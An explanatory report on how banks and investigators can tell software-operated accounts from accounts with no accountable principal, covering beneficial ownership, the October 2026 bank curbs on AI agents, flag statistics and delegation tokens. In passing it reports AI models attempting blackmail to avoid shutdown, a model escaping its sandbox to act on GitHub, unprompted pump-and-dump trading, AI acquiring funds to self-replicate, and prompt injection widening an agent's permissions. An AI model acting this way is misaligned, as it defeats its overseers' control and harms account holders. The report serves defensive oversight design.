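# How to tell an automated account from one with no accountable person behind it

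## What an accountable principal is, and how one can be missing

Software has moved money for decades, in standing orders, payroll runs and trading programs. AI agents now do some of the same work on much looser instructions. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and carries out actions without a person approving each step. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) lists Visa, Mastercard, PayPal, Stripe and Google among the companies whose products let an agent shop and pay for a consumer, and describes several toolkits that connect an agent to a cryptocurrency wallet.

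A bank or an investigator who comes across an unfamiliar account therefore has to find out whether a person or a program operates it, and whether anybody answers for it. A program may pay bills for an owner who answers for every payment, and a swindler may operate an account by hand under a made-up name. People easily confuse the two questions because the account they fear most, one run by an AI system that has escaped human control, is operated by a program and has nobody who answers for it.

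An accountable principal is a real person, or an organisation run by real people, on whose behalf the account operates. The principal must know about the account, be able to stop it, and be within reach of legal action. The idea draws on agency law and on the rules about what banks must know about their customers.

### Principals, customers and beneficial owners

In agency law, a principal is a person who agrees to have someone else, the agent, act on their behalf and under their control. The agent must also consent (American Law Institute, *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, 2006). A homeowner who asks a broker to sell the house is a principal, and so is a company whose purchasing manager orders stock. The agent gains the power to affect the principal's legal relations (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025), so a contract the purchasing manager signs binds the company.

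Despite its name, an AI agent is not an agent in this sense. Under current US agency law, a computer program is an instrument of the person who uses it. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) finds that the technical and legal ideas of an agent only partly overlap. Computer scientists and lawyers both worry about incomplete instructions, and both have ways of holding an agent to what its principal wants. Computer scientists have paid much less attention to loyalty and to the third parties who deal with an agent. A bank that receives an instruction from software is such a third party, and it has to know whose instruction it is.

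Banks address this through customer due diligence, the checks by which a financial firm establishes who its customer is and what the account is for. The identity checks are often called "know your customer". The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that works against money laundering and terrorist financing, sets the international standard. Countries carry out the recommendations in FATF (2012), last amended in June 2026, through their own measures.

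When the customer is a company, the name on the account does little to identify who is accountable, so the bank has to look for the beneficial owner. FATF's 2023 definition, quoted in *Beneficial Ownership Transparency* (Knobel, 2024), covers the natural person or persons (human beings, not companies) who ultimately own or control a customer. Andres Knobel is the lead beneficial ownership researcher at the Tax Justice Network, which campaigns for financial transparency. *Beneficial Ownership of Bank Accounts & Exchange of Information* (Knobel, 2026) sets out the order in which a bank searches. It first looks for anyone with 25% of the shares. If it finds nobody, or has doubts, it looks for anyone who controls the company by other means. If that also fails, it records a senior manager. For a trust, the bank identifies all the parties, including the settlor who set it up, the trustees and the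 beneficiaries.

This search nearly always produces a name, but the person named may not be an accountable principal. If the bank finds nobody else, it records a senior manager, who may direct very little. A small child can be the beneficiary of a trust without knowing that the trust has a bank account. The search can also miss the people in control. Knobel observes in *Beneficial ownership definitions* that most definitions rest on shareholdings or voting rights, although people can control a company without holding any shares.

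Tax Justice Network's *When AI runs a company, who is the beneficial owner?* (2025) proposes widening the definition of a beneficial owner to include anyone who benefits from an AI-controlled company, especially financially. Colombia already counts benefits such as the right to dividends. The proposal would give authorities a person to hold liable where nobody seems to be in control, and payments to someone are a good lead for an investigator. But a person who benefits isn't necessarily an accountable principal, since someone can receive payments from an account they have no power to close.

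### The four parts of accountability

An accountable principal has to be a real person who exists now, as well as on the day the account opened. Under the American Law Institute's rules, an individual has the capacity to be a principal only if he or she could act in person when the agent acts. An organisation qualifies because people inside it make decisions. A company in which nobody makes decisions still has a registration number and an address, but an investigator who writes to that address will find no one who can give an explanation.

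That person also has to know that the account exists. Agency begins with the principal's assent. If a thief opens an account with a woman's passport details, she has not assented to it and will not notice when it starts to do harm. A principal does not have to know about each payment, though. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that AI agents already make countless decisions that no human reviews or ratifies, and that people delegate to them for this reason.

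An accountable principal also needs the power to stop the account. A human agent must stop acting once the principal revokes the agent's authority and the agent has notice of it. With software, the principal also needs a practical means, such as a working password, a key she can withdraw or a bank that will take her call. How much control this requires is open to dispute. The Tax Justice Network piece contrasts two companies. One runs on a smart contract, a self-executing program on a blockchain, which buys gold below one price and sells it above another. The human who wrote that rule still controls the company, much as a settlor's instructions govern a trust. The other runs on an AI system whose decisions even its developers cannot predict or control. That company's founder only paid for the service, has no influence on what the company does and could not reasonably count as its beneficial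 owner on grounds of control.

The power to stop is a lower bar than that. A founder who cannot foresee any of the software's decisions may still be able to end whatever it is doing by closing the company's bank account. She loses that power if she gives up every key and all signing authority. LoPucki (2018) draws a similar line in *Algorithmic Entities*, where an algorithm can count as the controller of a company even though a human wrote it, provided that the human can no longer modify it.

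Finally, the law has to be able to reach the person. Arbel and colleagues point out that a principal whose identity is known may still live outside the jurisdiction, have no assets to pay a judgment, be impossible to find, or be dead.

### Why sanctions need a person

In *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025), an ACAMS Today article for people who work against financial crime, Knobel gives the main argument for insisting on someone within the law's reach, which is that penalties might not deter an AI agent. Criminals already abuse companies, he writes, but a human being, such as a drug trafficker or a corrupt politician, is always responsible. Deterrence theory assumes that these people weigh the likelihood of getting caught and the harshness of the penalty. An AI agent that had decided on its own to set up a company and sell drugs online might be indifferent to both. Limited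 liability makes the problem worse. Courts can sometimes hold the directors or owners of an ordinary company liable for its debts if they acted illegally, but an AI agent could create hundreds of companies with nobody behind them to pursue. Knobel calls his article exploratory and the scenario hypothetical, though he adds that humanless companies may already exist without anyone checking.

LoPucki had made a fuller version of the argument seven years earlier. He noted that a person who runs a company also faces pressures milder than prison, since colleagues, friends and relatives can shame them out of a plan that is legal but abhorrent. Software is also easy to copy. If three copies of the same program each controlled a company in a different country, a court that seized one company's assets would leave the other two companies untouched.

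Shawn Bayern, a law professor, disagreed with LoPucki and saw little new danger here. According to LoPucki, Bayern argued that software could do anything a company without humans would let it do if it had one willing human collaborator, and that the people who control existing companies can already leave every decision to an algorithm. This is true of what the software could do, but it leaves out that the police can arrest the human collaborator.

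Arbel and colleagues raise a better objection. They think the law can deter AI systems because an AI agent needs money, energy and computing power whatever its goal, and the threat of losing them gives it a reason to obey. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, find a precedent in maritime law, where a court can arrest a ship whose owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies and sell it to pay a claim. They suggest that courts could likewise seize the operating capital of an AI that has no owner.

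If this is right, Knobel's claim is too broad, since forfeiture might work where prison cannot. But that depends on two unproven assumptions. The first is that an AI system would change its behavior at the prospect of losing its funds. Kolt (2026) warns that incentives and enforcement might not work on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale. The second is that the authorities could find the funds and take them. A bank can freeze an account, but Marino and Juels argue that nobody can freeze an account or reverse a payment on a blockchain, and that control is possible mainly at the exchanges and custodians that connect it to the ordinary economy.

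The two camps propose similar safeguards. Arbel and colleagues would let AI systems run a new kind of company, but only if identifiable humans owned it. Knobel wants every company to have at least one human whose identity an official or a licensed professional has confirmed, at incorporation and again whenever ownership changes.

### Who operates the account, and who answers for it

The question of who operates an account and the question of who answers for it vary independently, which gives four combinations.

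| | Accountable principal | No accountable principal |
|---|---|---|
| Operated by hand | A shopkeeper pays her suppliers from her phone. | A fraudster types in payments from an account that he opened under an invented name. |
| Operated by software | A family's AI agent reorders groceries on a card with a monthly limit. | An automated newsletter goes on collecting subscriptions and paying for its server long after anyone can say who owns it. |

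The fraudster shows that an account can lack an accountable principal and still have a human behind it. He exists, he knows of the account and he can stop it, but he has put himself out of the law's reach because nothing on file leads to him. If he handed the typing over to a program, the account would move down a row in the table, but the bank still wouldn't know who he is.

### Six conditions an account can be in

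An account can lack an accountable principal in several quite different ways. An investigator has to distinguish these from each other and from the two situations in which a principal is present.

| Condition | Example | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Principal present and in control | A plumber's AI agent pays invoices below a limit that he set, and he reads the statement every week. | Nothing |
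| Principal present, agent exceeds its authority | An agent with instructions to buy printer paper also buys a year of design software. | Permission for that purchase |
| Stand-in | A student opens an account for a fee and hands over the login. | The account does not operate for the student |
| Fictitious owner | The passport on file shows a face that an image generator produced. | A real person, or that person's knowledge if the identity is a stolen one |
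| Lapsed principal | A trading program keeps trading after its owner dies. | Anyone who can still stop it |
| None by design | Two companies own each other, and a program manages both. | All four parts, from the start |

An agent that exceeds its authority breaks a duty that agency law imposes on every human agent, but the bank can still call somebody. Stand-ins are a harder case. The student exists, knows of the account, has an address and could ask the bank to close it, so on paper she has all four parts of accountability. She falls short because the account serves someone else, who is hidden. In his ACAMS Today article, Knobel mentions that an AI agent might hire such a person remotely to open a company on its behalf. At least one human would then be involved, if only nominally.

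A lapsed principal is hard to detect at the time of the lapse. A program that earns its own server costs can keep running after its principal dies, and its payments look the same as before. Under the American Law Institute's rule, the death of an individual principal ends the agent's authority, but as against a third party only once the third party has notice of the death. Other accounts may belong to companies with no principal by design. *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) defends the view that American company statutes already allow software to own property and make contracts through such companies, against critics who expect the courts to prevent it.

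These conditions describe accounts, and a single AI agent may be connected to several accounts in different conditions. In an example from Knobel in ACAMS Today, someone asks an agent to design the most appealing shoe. The agent decides that sales would prove the shoe's appeal, so it impersonates a human to register a company and open a bank account. The person who made the request is real and can be reached, and may well be a principal who controls the account that pays for the agent. But the shoe company's account has a fictitious owner, and the only human connected with it doesn't know it exists.

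### Money, and the limits of looking for a missing principal

An AI system outside human control would need money first for computing power, because it cannot do anything without a machine to run on. Marino and Juels add that money also provides capital, goods, services and human assistants. They treat cryptocurrency as a step towards self-replication, since each copy needs a server that somebody has to pay for. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, includes in its assessment of self-replication whether a model can set up a working Bitcoin wallet. One AI agent with a wallet, Terminal of Truths, promoted a cryptocurrency token called $GOAT until its own holding was worth more than $1 million.

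Software can hire people to do what it cannot do itself. LoPucki borrows Bayern's example of a program that runs a chain of vending machines. The program hires someone to install and stock each machine, verifies the work and pays in Bitcoin. A company without human controllers could also hire people to open bank accounts, meet customers and appear in court.

LoPucki argued that a program that extorted a ransom in Bitcoin would still need an identity to lease an office, open a bank account or order goods from Amazon. Identity checks by banks and payment firms matter here because an uncontrolled system would face them when it tried to turn its balance into something useful.

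The dangerous case, then, is an AI system that directs money while nobody is answerable for it, but a missing principal is neither necessary nor sufficient for danger. AI agents can do harm even when their owners are present, careful and easy to find. Arbel and colleagues compare the owner to an employer whose worker goes on a violent rampage for his own reasons. The employer often could not have known, and could not watch every employee all the time. They cite agents trained to trade shares that discovered pump-and-dump schemes, in which a trader inflates a price to sell at the top, although no human had asked for one. They also cite experiments in which AI models attempted blackmail to avoid a shutdown, under conditions the researchers had arranged. An investigator who checked only for an accountable principal would have passed all of these systems.

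An abandoned program may do no harm. The newsletter in the table, which comes from Fagan's *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026), gathers articles from the web, mails them to subscribers and pays its own bills. If the record of its ownership disappeared, it would carry on as before. Fagan's concern about such programs is mainly tax, because the state cannot easily tax income that it cannot trace to an owner, and untaxed software could undercut competitors who pay. He accepts that owners may cut the link deliberately to gain this advantage, but they may also lose it through carelessness. A bank that finds the newsletter's account has an owner to trace and perhaps a tax authority to inform, but so far no evidence of an AI system pursuing its own aims.

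## What an automation flag can and cannot show

A bank usually notices an account like the newsletter's through an automation flag, a monitoring result which indicates that software rather than a person operates the account. The flag is direct evidence about what operates the account, but only indirect evidence about who answers for it. The strength of that indirect evidence depends on how many of the bank's ordinary customers also use software to operate their accounts.

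### How a bank recognises software

Monitoring systems check timing, speed, and data about the device and session. A person pays bills at uneven intervals and stops while she sleeps, whereas a program may send a payment at two minutes past every hour all week. A program can also complete a payment form in a fraction of a second. Its login may come from a rented server in a data centre, or its session may contain none of the mouse movements and typing mistakes that people make. All of these signals can mislead. A password manager fills in a form instantly, and an employee who connects through her company's network may appear to log in from a data centre.

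An agent that logs in with the customer's own password is harder to spot. The law firm Hunton, in a note on the events of October 2026, says the bank's systems cannot distinguish such an agent from the customer, because it has the same permissions and leaves no separate record. But Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* reports that a banking source told Reuters that banks typically spot and block transactions by agents using customers' logins. Both may be right, since a bank cannot tell from a correct password who typed it but might tell from the speed and timing of what follows. Neither source gives a detection rate, and a bank knows only about the agents it catches.

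### How much activity is automated

In July 2025 a systems employee at JPMorgan Chase wrote a memo about data aggregators, firms such as Plaid that connect a customer's bank account to budgeting and payment apps. Third parties had sent the bank 1.89 billion requests for data in June, and customers had started only 13% of them, according to Advisor Perspectives' *In JPMorgan’s Data Deal With Plaid, the Giants Cement Their Position* (2025). Software sent the other requests, about 1.6 billion, automatically.

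The 13% depends on what counts as a customer starting a request. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Chase Says Most API Calls Come From FinTechs* cites a CNBC report that the other requests helped financial technology companies to improve their products, prevent fraud or harvest data for sale. Plaid replied that customers authorize every request when they sign up. JPMorgan was preparing to charge these companies for access, so it had an interest in showing how heavily they used its systems. But the two claims can both be true, with software making most of the requests and a customer having consented to each one.

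A bank cannot infer the share of automated accounts from the share of automated requests, because software makes far more requests than people do. *In JPMorgan's Deal With Plaid, the Giants Win* (Rubinstein, 2025) cites Bank of America data showing that people log on to their banking apps about twice every three days. According to the JPMorgan memo, aggregators access accounts several times a day, even when the customer is not using the app. Suppose that one customer in five has connected an aggregator and that it checks the account four times a day. For every hundred customers, people would log on about 67 times a day and software 80 times. More than half of the visits would be automated, although 80 of the hundred customers had not connected an aggregator.

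The JPMorgan figure covers only requests for data, so it can't be applied to payments, securities trading or transfers of stablecoins, which are cryptocurrency tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. The gap between activity and accounts is probably wider in those areas. A trading program can place thousands of orders in a day, and one program moving stablecoins between two wallets can make more transfers than all the grocery shoppers in a town. Any such figure also depends on how "automated" is defined. A standing order for rent is literally an automated payment, but few people would call the tenant's account automated.

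AI agents are a small part of this so far. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* reports a survey in which 37% of AI "power users" already treat AI as their main tool for managing their finances. But these are the keenest users, and some may only ask a chatbot about a budget without giving it access to an account. An analyst at the research firm Forrester told Wired that most people don't even know what agents are, according to Realtid's *Bankerna*. Clients of the brokerage Charles Schwab do trade through AI models and programmed connections. Chief executive Rick Wurster said this trading is growing but did not say how large it is.

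### The bank restrictions of October 2026

In September 2026 Meta released Muse, a personal AI agent that can browse, fill in forms and make purchases for its user. It topped the app download charts, and OpenAI released an agent called Dots a few weeks later. Some customers gave agents like these their banking passwords. In October several large American institutions acted to stop customers from doing this or to make them bear the risk.

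| Institution | Date | What it did | What it still allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | October 13 | Blocked outside agents from acting in retail customers' accounts | Reading data such as balances through connectors like Plaid |
| Charles Schwab | October 15 | Blocked agents that log in as the client | Connections that Schwab controls, with no power to move money |
| Citigroup | October 16 | Barred agents from logging in or making transactions | Limited reading of data through approved providers |
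| Wells Fargo | Terms effective November 24 | Made the customer responsible for whatever an agent does | Use of agents at the customer's own risk |

Summaries of the episode disagree about how many firms imposed a block. Hunton writes that four firms chose a hard block while Wells Fargo rewrote its terms instead, but its table has only four rows, including one for Wells Fargo. The same text in National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* keeps the firms' names in the table, which lists blocks by JPMorgan, Schwab and Citigroup. PYMNTS reaches four by adding Bank of America, which may be the source of Hunton's number. Morgan Stanley would be a fifth, since Mint's *JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo tighten controls*, which relays Reuters, reports that the bank had blocked third-party agents although it had not encountered any rogue ones. Wells Fargo is hard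 to classify because it told reporters after October 22 that it had taken steps to block unauthorized agents, according to Protos' *Bank stocks crashed by $22 billion after AI access scare*.

The brokerage Robinhood, by contrast, had announced in May that customers could connect outside agents to trade shares and make card purchases without approving each transaction.

#### The new terms

Under Wells Fargo's new terms, the bank treats every instruction from an agent as authorized by the customer, even when the agent goes beyond what the customer allowed. The bank accepts no duty to monitor agents and may limit or end their access at any time. Realtid describes an unusual further requirement that customers who withdraw an agent's authority keep proof of the withdrawal and produce it on request. They remain responsible until the bank has notice. A spokesperson for the bank explained that customers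 can grant and withdraw authority outside its systems, where it cannot always see the change. A consultant at Wolters Kluwer asked what would happen if a customer could prove that she had told the agent to stop and it had carried on.

JPMorgan's revised agreement has a similar effect. Hunton gives its effective date as January 1, 2027, while Realtid dates the change to October 27, perhaps the day the bank published it. Citigroup made a similar change in November, and its customers bear the loss even if someone hacks the agent or the agent leaks their login details. PNC and Citizens adopted the same position, according to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*. These clauses apply only to the extent that the law lets a bank disclaim responsibility.

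#### Schwab's count of blocked attempts

Schwab is the only firm in the episode that gave figures for how often it blocked agents. Wurster told Bloomberg in mid-October that this happened ten to twenty times a week for major agents, according to Digital Trends' *US banks want to block AI agents from moving your money*. By October 28 he was telling financial advisers that a particular agent might try to log in 30, 40 or 50 times a week (Cohen, 2026, *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts*). Attempts may have increased, but the two figures may also count different things, because Hunton describes the earlier one as attempts to move money and the later one concerns logins.

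Either way, the attempts are rare. Schwab had more than 39 million active brokerage accounts in March 2026, according to Briefs, so 50 attempts a week comes to one for every 780,000 accounts. Wurster concluded that few clients want to hand their finances to an agent. His count cannot quite establish that, because it leaves out agents that Schwab failed to notice and clients who gave up after hearing of the block. But even if Schwab missed 99 attempts for each one it caught, there would still be only one attempt a week for every 7,800 accounts.

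#### Why the banks acted

The executives mostly talked about security and liability. Wurster said that neither Schwab nor the client could control an outside agent, and asked who would be liable if something went wrong. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, warned of rogue agents that might number in the thousands, and said that customers who let an agent in should understand that they were accepting a transfer of liability (Pan, 2026, *Charles Schwab, JPMorgan Restrict Third-Party AI Agents Over Security Risk*). Hunton lists the banks' concerns in more detail. An agent that holds the customer's password defeats multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity such as a code sent to a phone. A malicious bot can pose as a legitimate agent, and a fraudster can feed an agent false payment instructions. Hunton also reports that regulators welcomed the restrictions in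 private and said that the rules on authorization might need clarifying.

Hunton also lists deposit flight. Torsten Sløk, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, had warned in September that agents could automatically move households' cash to wherever it earned most. Checking accounts pay about 0.1% on average, while some online accounts pay 3.3% to 5%. Banks fund their loans with cheap checking deposits, and one estimate put the possible cost to banks at $47 billion a year. Charlie Scharf, chief executive of Wells Fargo, called the fear "completely overdone" because anyone who wants a higher rate can already move money online quickly.

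It is hard to say how much this influenced the banks. They had good security reasons and would probably have acted on those alone. Still, JPMorgan evidently accepts software that moves customers' cash to earn a better return when the bank runs it. It has started a pilot of its own tool, Smart Cash, which forecasts a customer's cash flow and moves money to increase the yield, according to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts*.

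The access that is still permitted follows the same pattern. JPMorgan and Citigroup let outside software read balances through approved connectors. Schwab is testing a connection that lets traders link an AI model to its systems using a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Schwab keeps control of the login, and the model cannot move client funds.

#### Known customers

The banks in this episode had opened the accounts for customers they had identified and could telephone. In *Scoop*, the Axios report that brought the matter to wide attention on October 22, Mills (2026) explains that agents generally entered accounts with the user's permission and login. Under the six conditions, the principal was therefore present. At worst, the reports describe agents exceeding their authority. Some contacted call centres or appeared to take steps that no user had asked for. Gulf News found no confirmed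 case of a customer losing money.

The contract terms depend on a known customer. When Wells Fargo treats an agent's instruction as the customer's own, it assigns the loss to somebody who can pay, which would be impossible if the owner on file were fictitious.

So the banks used the blocks to address security, liability and business concerns. They did not use them to test whether anyone was accountable, and could hardly have done so. One bank executive told Mills that it was a struggle to tell whether a user had authorized an agent or the agent had got into the account on its own. Outsiders added to the confusion. American Banker had to correct a story that wrongly reported an AI breach at Morgan Stanley, and five large banks lost a combined $22.8 billion in market value within hours of the Axios report.

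### The likelihood ratio of a flag

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a flag indicates that an account has no accountable principal. It is the frequency of the flagged trait among accounts without an accountable principal, divided by its frequency among accounts with one. A ratio of 10 means the trait is ten times as common in the first group. A ratio of 1 means it is equally common in both, so the investigator learns nothing from it.

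For an automation flag, the calculation needs three quantities:

- *a*, the share of legitimate accounts that software operates
- *d*, the detection rate, or the probability that the monitoring system flags an account that software operates
- *f*, the false-alarm rate, or the probability that it flags an account that a person operates by hand

Assume for now that software operates every account without a principal. The system then flags such an account with probability *d*. A legitimate account can receive a flag in two ways. Either software operates it and the system notices, which has probability *a·d*, or a person operates it and the system makes a mistake, which has probability (1 − *a*)·*f*. Adding these gives the probability of a flag on a legitimate account, and the likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second:

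**likelihood ratio = d / (a·d + (1 − a)·f)**

A good detector might flag 95% of accounts run by software (*d* = 0.95) and 1% of accounts run by people (*f* = 0.01). At a bank where software runs 60% of legitimate accounts, that detector would flag 574 of every 1,000 legitimate accounts: 570 of the 600 run by software and, wrongly, 4 of the 400 run by people. It would flag 950 of every 1,000 accounts without a principal, assuming software runs them all. An account without a principal is therefore about 1.7 times as likely to be flagged as a legitimate one (0.95 / 0.574).

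| Share of legitimate accounts run by software (*a*) | Share of legitimate accounts flagged | Likelihood ratio | Ratio with a perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.9% | 49 | 100 |
| 60% | 57.4% | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 90% | 85.6% | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The three shares and the values of *d* and *f* are illustrative, not measured at any bank. Which share is realistic depends on what the flag detects. If it detects only AI agents that log in with a customer's password, the share is probably well below 1%, based on Schwab's numbers. The share could be many times higher if the flag detects any software that accesses an account, including the aggregators.

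The last column shows why a bank cannot solve the problem with better monitoring. A perfect detector would catch every program and never flag a person, so *d* would be 1, *f* would be 0, and the formula would reduce to 1/*a*. When only 1% of legitimate accounts run on software, perfecting the detector doubles the ratio. At 60%, the ratio stays the same after rounding. The detector already finds automated accounts, but most of the ones it finds belong to honest customers.

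### One hundred accounts among ten million

Accounts that lack an accountable principal are rare, which limits what even a ratio of 49 can show. Suppose that a bank has ten million accounts and 100 of them lack such a principal. An investigator who picked accounts at random would find one in every 100,000.

If software operates 1% of the legitimate accounts, the system flags 95 of the 100 and about 194,000 legitimate accounts, so roughly one flag in 2,000 is a true case. Flagging is much better than picking accounts at random, but an investigator who treated each flagged customer as a suspect would almost always be wrong.

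With software operating 60% of them, the system still flags the same 95, along with about 5.7 million legitimate accounts. About one flag in 60,000 is a true case, which is not much better than one in 100,000. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each flag and worked 1,800 hours a year would need about 530 years to check them all. In the 1% case, the work would take one reviewer 18 years, or a team of 18 one year.

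The number of accounts without a principal is also an assumption. If it were 10,000 instead of 100, about one flag in 600 would be a true case at a 60% share. The likelihood ratio would still be 1.7, because it does not depend on that number.

### When dangerous accounts look human

The calculation so far favours the flag because it assumes that every account with no accountable person behind it is run by software, and that the system detects this software as easily as any other. Neither assumption is safe. The fraudster in the earlier table enters his payments by hand, and a stand-in may personally operate an account on somebody else's instructions. Software that nobody answers for may also be harder to detect, because whoever runs it has a reason to make it look human, unlike a customer whose agent pays the gas bill.

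Suppose accounts without a principal trigger the flag only 30% of the time. At a 60% share, the system still flags 57.4% of legitimate accounts, so the ratio falls to 0.30 / 0.574, or about 0.5. A flagged account is then less likely than an unflagged one to lack a principal. Of the 100 accounts without one, 30 are among 5.7 million flagged accounts, or one in about 190,000, and 70 are among 4.3 million unflagged accounts, or one in about 61,000.

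The reversal happens whenever dangerous accounts trigger the flag less often than legitimate accounts do. If 1% of legitimate customers use software, about 2% of legitimate accounts trigger the flag. A flag that catches 30% of dangerous accounts is then still useful, because they trigger it 15 times as often. As more legitimate customers adopt software, more of their accounts trigger the flag, and dangerous accounts need less disguise to be flagged less often than legitimate ones.

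A bank might bring the share of accounts run by software back down by giving honest software a separate way to connect. Hunton suggests that banks consider an approved connection with separate permissions and limits for each agent, and Meta is developing a protocol called Poppy that lets an agent declare itself. If six million of the ten million accounts run on software and 5.9 million of these move to the approved connection, software would operate only about 2.4% of the remaining 4.1 million. At the original detection rate of 95%, a flag on one of those remaining accounts would again have a ratio of about 29. This helps only if accounts without a principal cannot also use the approved connection, so the bank would have to check who authorized each agent.

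### What a flag is good for

A bank can use the flag to choose which account holders to ask about who authorized the software. It has no reason to ask a customer who pays every bill by hand which agent she has authorized. If software operates the account, somebody should be able to explain who set it up, what it may do and how to turn it off. An honest customer can answer in a minute, and being asked doesn't imply that she did anything wrong.

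Asking nearly six million people at once would be impractical, but a bank can ask only those whose accounts have software that moves money, not just aggregators that read balances. Hunton advises banks to show their terms on AI agents in the app when a customer registers a new device, and to give staff scripts that record an agent's name and provider. A bank could also ask about authority when the customer registers the device. Customers grant and withdraw authority where the bank cannot see it, which is Wells Fargo's difficulty, so there is reason to ask again from time to time.

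The flag can also help detect account takeover, in which an intruder gains control of a real customer's account, but only if the intruder uses software. The bank compares the account with its own past, not with other customers. If a woman has logged on by phone every other day for six years and a program starts sending payments from her account at night, the change is suspicious however many other customers use software. In the formula, *a* becomes the share of legitimate accounts that switch to software in a given week. If that were 0.5%, a switch from manual use to software would have a ratio of about 65 for takeovers by software, even at a bank where most accounts were already automated.

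A customer who gave Muse her password yesterday would produce the same change as a takeover. But the bank can call the customer on the number it held before the change and ask whether the program is hers. If the account was taken over, the real customer can say it isn't.

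## Tracing an agent's authority to someone who answers for it

The first question to ask about an automated account is whose authority it acts on, because the answer leads to a person who can be checked. A bank can find out by phoning a customer to ask whether the program in her account is hers. But phoning every such customer is slow, and a shop that receives an order from an unfamiliar agent has nobody to phone. Several groups have therefore designed delegation credentials, which are verifiable records that a named principal authorized a particular agent to do particular things. The agent presents its credential with its requests. Checks of this kind are often called "know your agent".

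### How a delegation credential works

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, set out one design in detail. They build on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, two widely used standards for logging in and for giving one online service limited access to an account at another. A traveller can use OAuth, for instance, to let her calendar read her itinerary from an airline. Take the plumber whose AI agent pays invoices below a limit that he set. Under this design he, his agent and his bank would go through six steps:

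1. The plumber proves who he is to an identity provider, a company such as Google that vouches for its users to other services. The provider issues an ID token, a small signed file with information about him.
2. He registers his agent with the provider. A second token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations. The company that supplies the agent may do this in the background when he first sets it up.
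3. He issues a delegation token, which authorizes the agent to act for him. It contains a hash of each of the other two tokens, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, so nobody can attach the authorization to a different person or agent. The token can state limits, such as payments to listed suppliers of up to $500. It also has an expiry date, or an address where others can find out whether he has withdrawn it. He signs it with a secret digital key.
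4. The agent sends the bank a payment request together with the signed tokens.
5. The bank checks the signatures, confirms with the identity provider that the tokens are genuine, makes sure that the authorization is still in force, and compares the payment with the limits. If any of these checks fails, it refuses the payment.
6. When the plumber no longer wants the agent to pay his bills, he revokes the delegation token. Any service that checks afterwards will turn the agent away.

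The bank learns much more from this than from a correct password. It knows that software is making the request, which customer is accountable for it, and what he allowed. It can also keep the tokens in case of a dispute.

Revocation is the weakest of the six steps because it requires the principal to act and the bank to check, and a dead principal can't act. OAuth makes this worse in one respect, since its designers wanted access to continue while the user was away. An expiry date limits the harm. If a token lasts 90 days and only the plumber himself can renew it, his agent can go on paying for at most 90 days after he dies, and for 45 days on average if he is equally likely to die on any day of the period. With a one-year token, the average would be six months.

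Very short renewal periods also have a drawback. South and colleagues warn that people who face frequent requests for approval start granting them without reading. A plumber who renews his agent's authority with one tap every morning would prove that he is alive and has his phone, but not that he knows what the agent is doing.

### Limits that a bank can enforce

The plumber would probably prefer to tell his agent to "pay my regular suppliers", but a bank's computer cannot apply that instruction reliably. South and colleagues distinguish between limits on tasks, such as drafting a report, and limits on resources, such as the files or accounts an agent may use. Ordinary software can enforce a list of permitted accounts exactly, but this works poorly for open-ended tasks, and the lists become long.

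Their compromise is to let an AI model translate the plain instruction into exact rules, which the user then reviews. For the plumber, the result might be eleven account numbers, each with a monthly cap. They concede that he could overlook a mistake in the translation. An attacker might also hide instructions in text the model reads and trick it into writing broader permissions than the plumber intended.

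Exact rules hold even when an AI model misunderstands or ignores its instructions. A LessWrong post, *The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face weren't just …*, describes an OpenAI model that took about an hour to find a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and used it to propose a change to a public project on the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI had told the model to report only through the messaging service Slack, but the public instructions for the test conflicted with this, so it is debatable what the model had permission to do. A limit in a delegation token would at least be clear, and the bank would enforce it on its own computers, so it would still apply to an agent that had escaped its sandbox.

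### Other ways to show authority

Agarwal and Jones (2026), in *KYAPay Profile*, propose that an issuer, which is supposed to check identities, sign one token describing the human or organisation behind the agent, the platform that hosts the agent, and the agent itself. A shop can then block a single abusive customer without blocking everyone on the same platform. Each token also names its recipient, so a thief who copies it cannot use it elsewhere. They submitted the proposal as a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, and this version expired on 3 September 2026.

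The draft requires very little information about the principal. An email address is compulsory, but the name, phone number and result of any identity check are optional. One sample token gives a customer's full name, Mary Jane Doe, and her phone number, but records her identity as unverified. The same token marks the hosting platform, Acme Shopping Agents, as verified, so a shop that looked only for the word "verified" could easily believe that someone had checked the customer. The sample is valid for 366 days. It is only an illustration, but a real token on those terms could stay valid for a year after its principal was gone.

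Agarwal and Jones seem too generous in describing their tokens as a strong signal of human presence, since software can obtain an email address by itself. The sample also lacks the principal's own signature, which South and colleagues require on the delegation token. The issuer vouches for Mary Jane Doe, but nothing in the token shows that she agreed.

A payment card can fill part of this gap. The KYAPay draft allows a token to carry Visa or Mastercard credentials, with a substitute number in place of the real card number. Even if the shop has only an email address, an investigator can go to the bank that issued the card, which has a customer on file. The draft also allows payment in USDC, a stablecoin. If the coins come from a wallet whose keys the user holds, no intermediary has checked who the user is.

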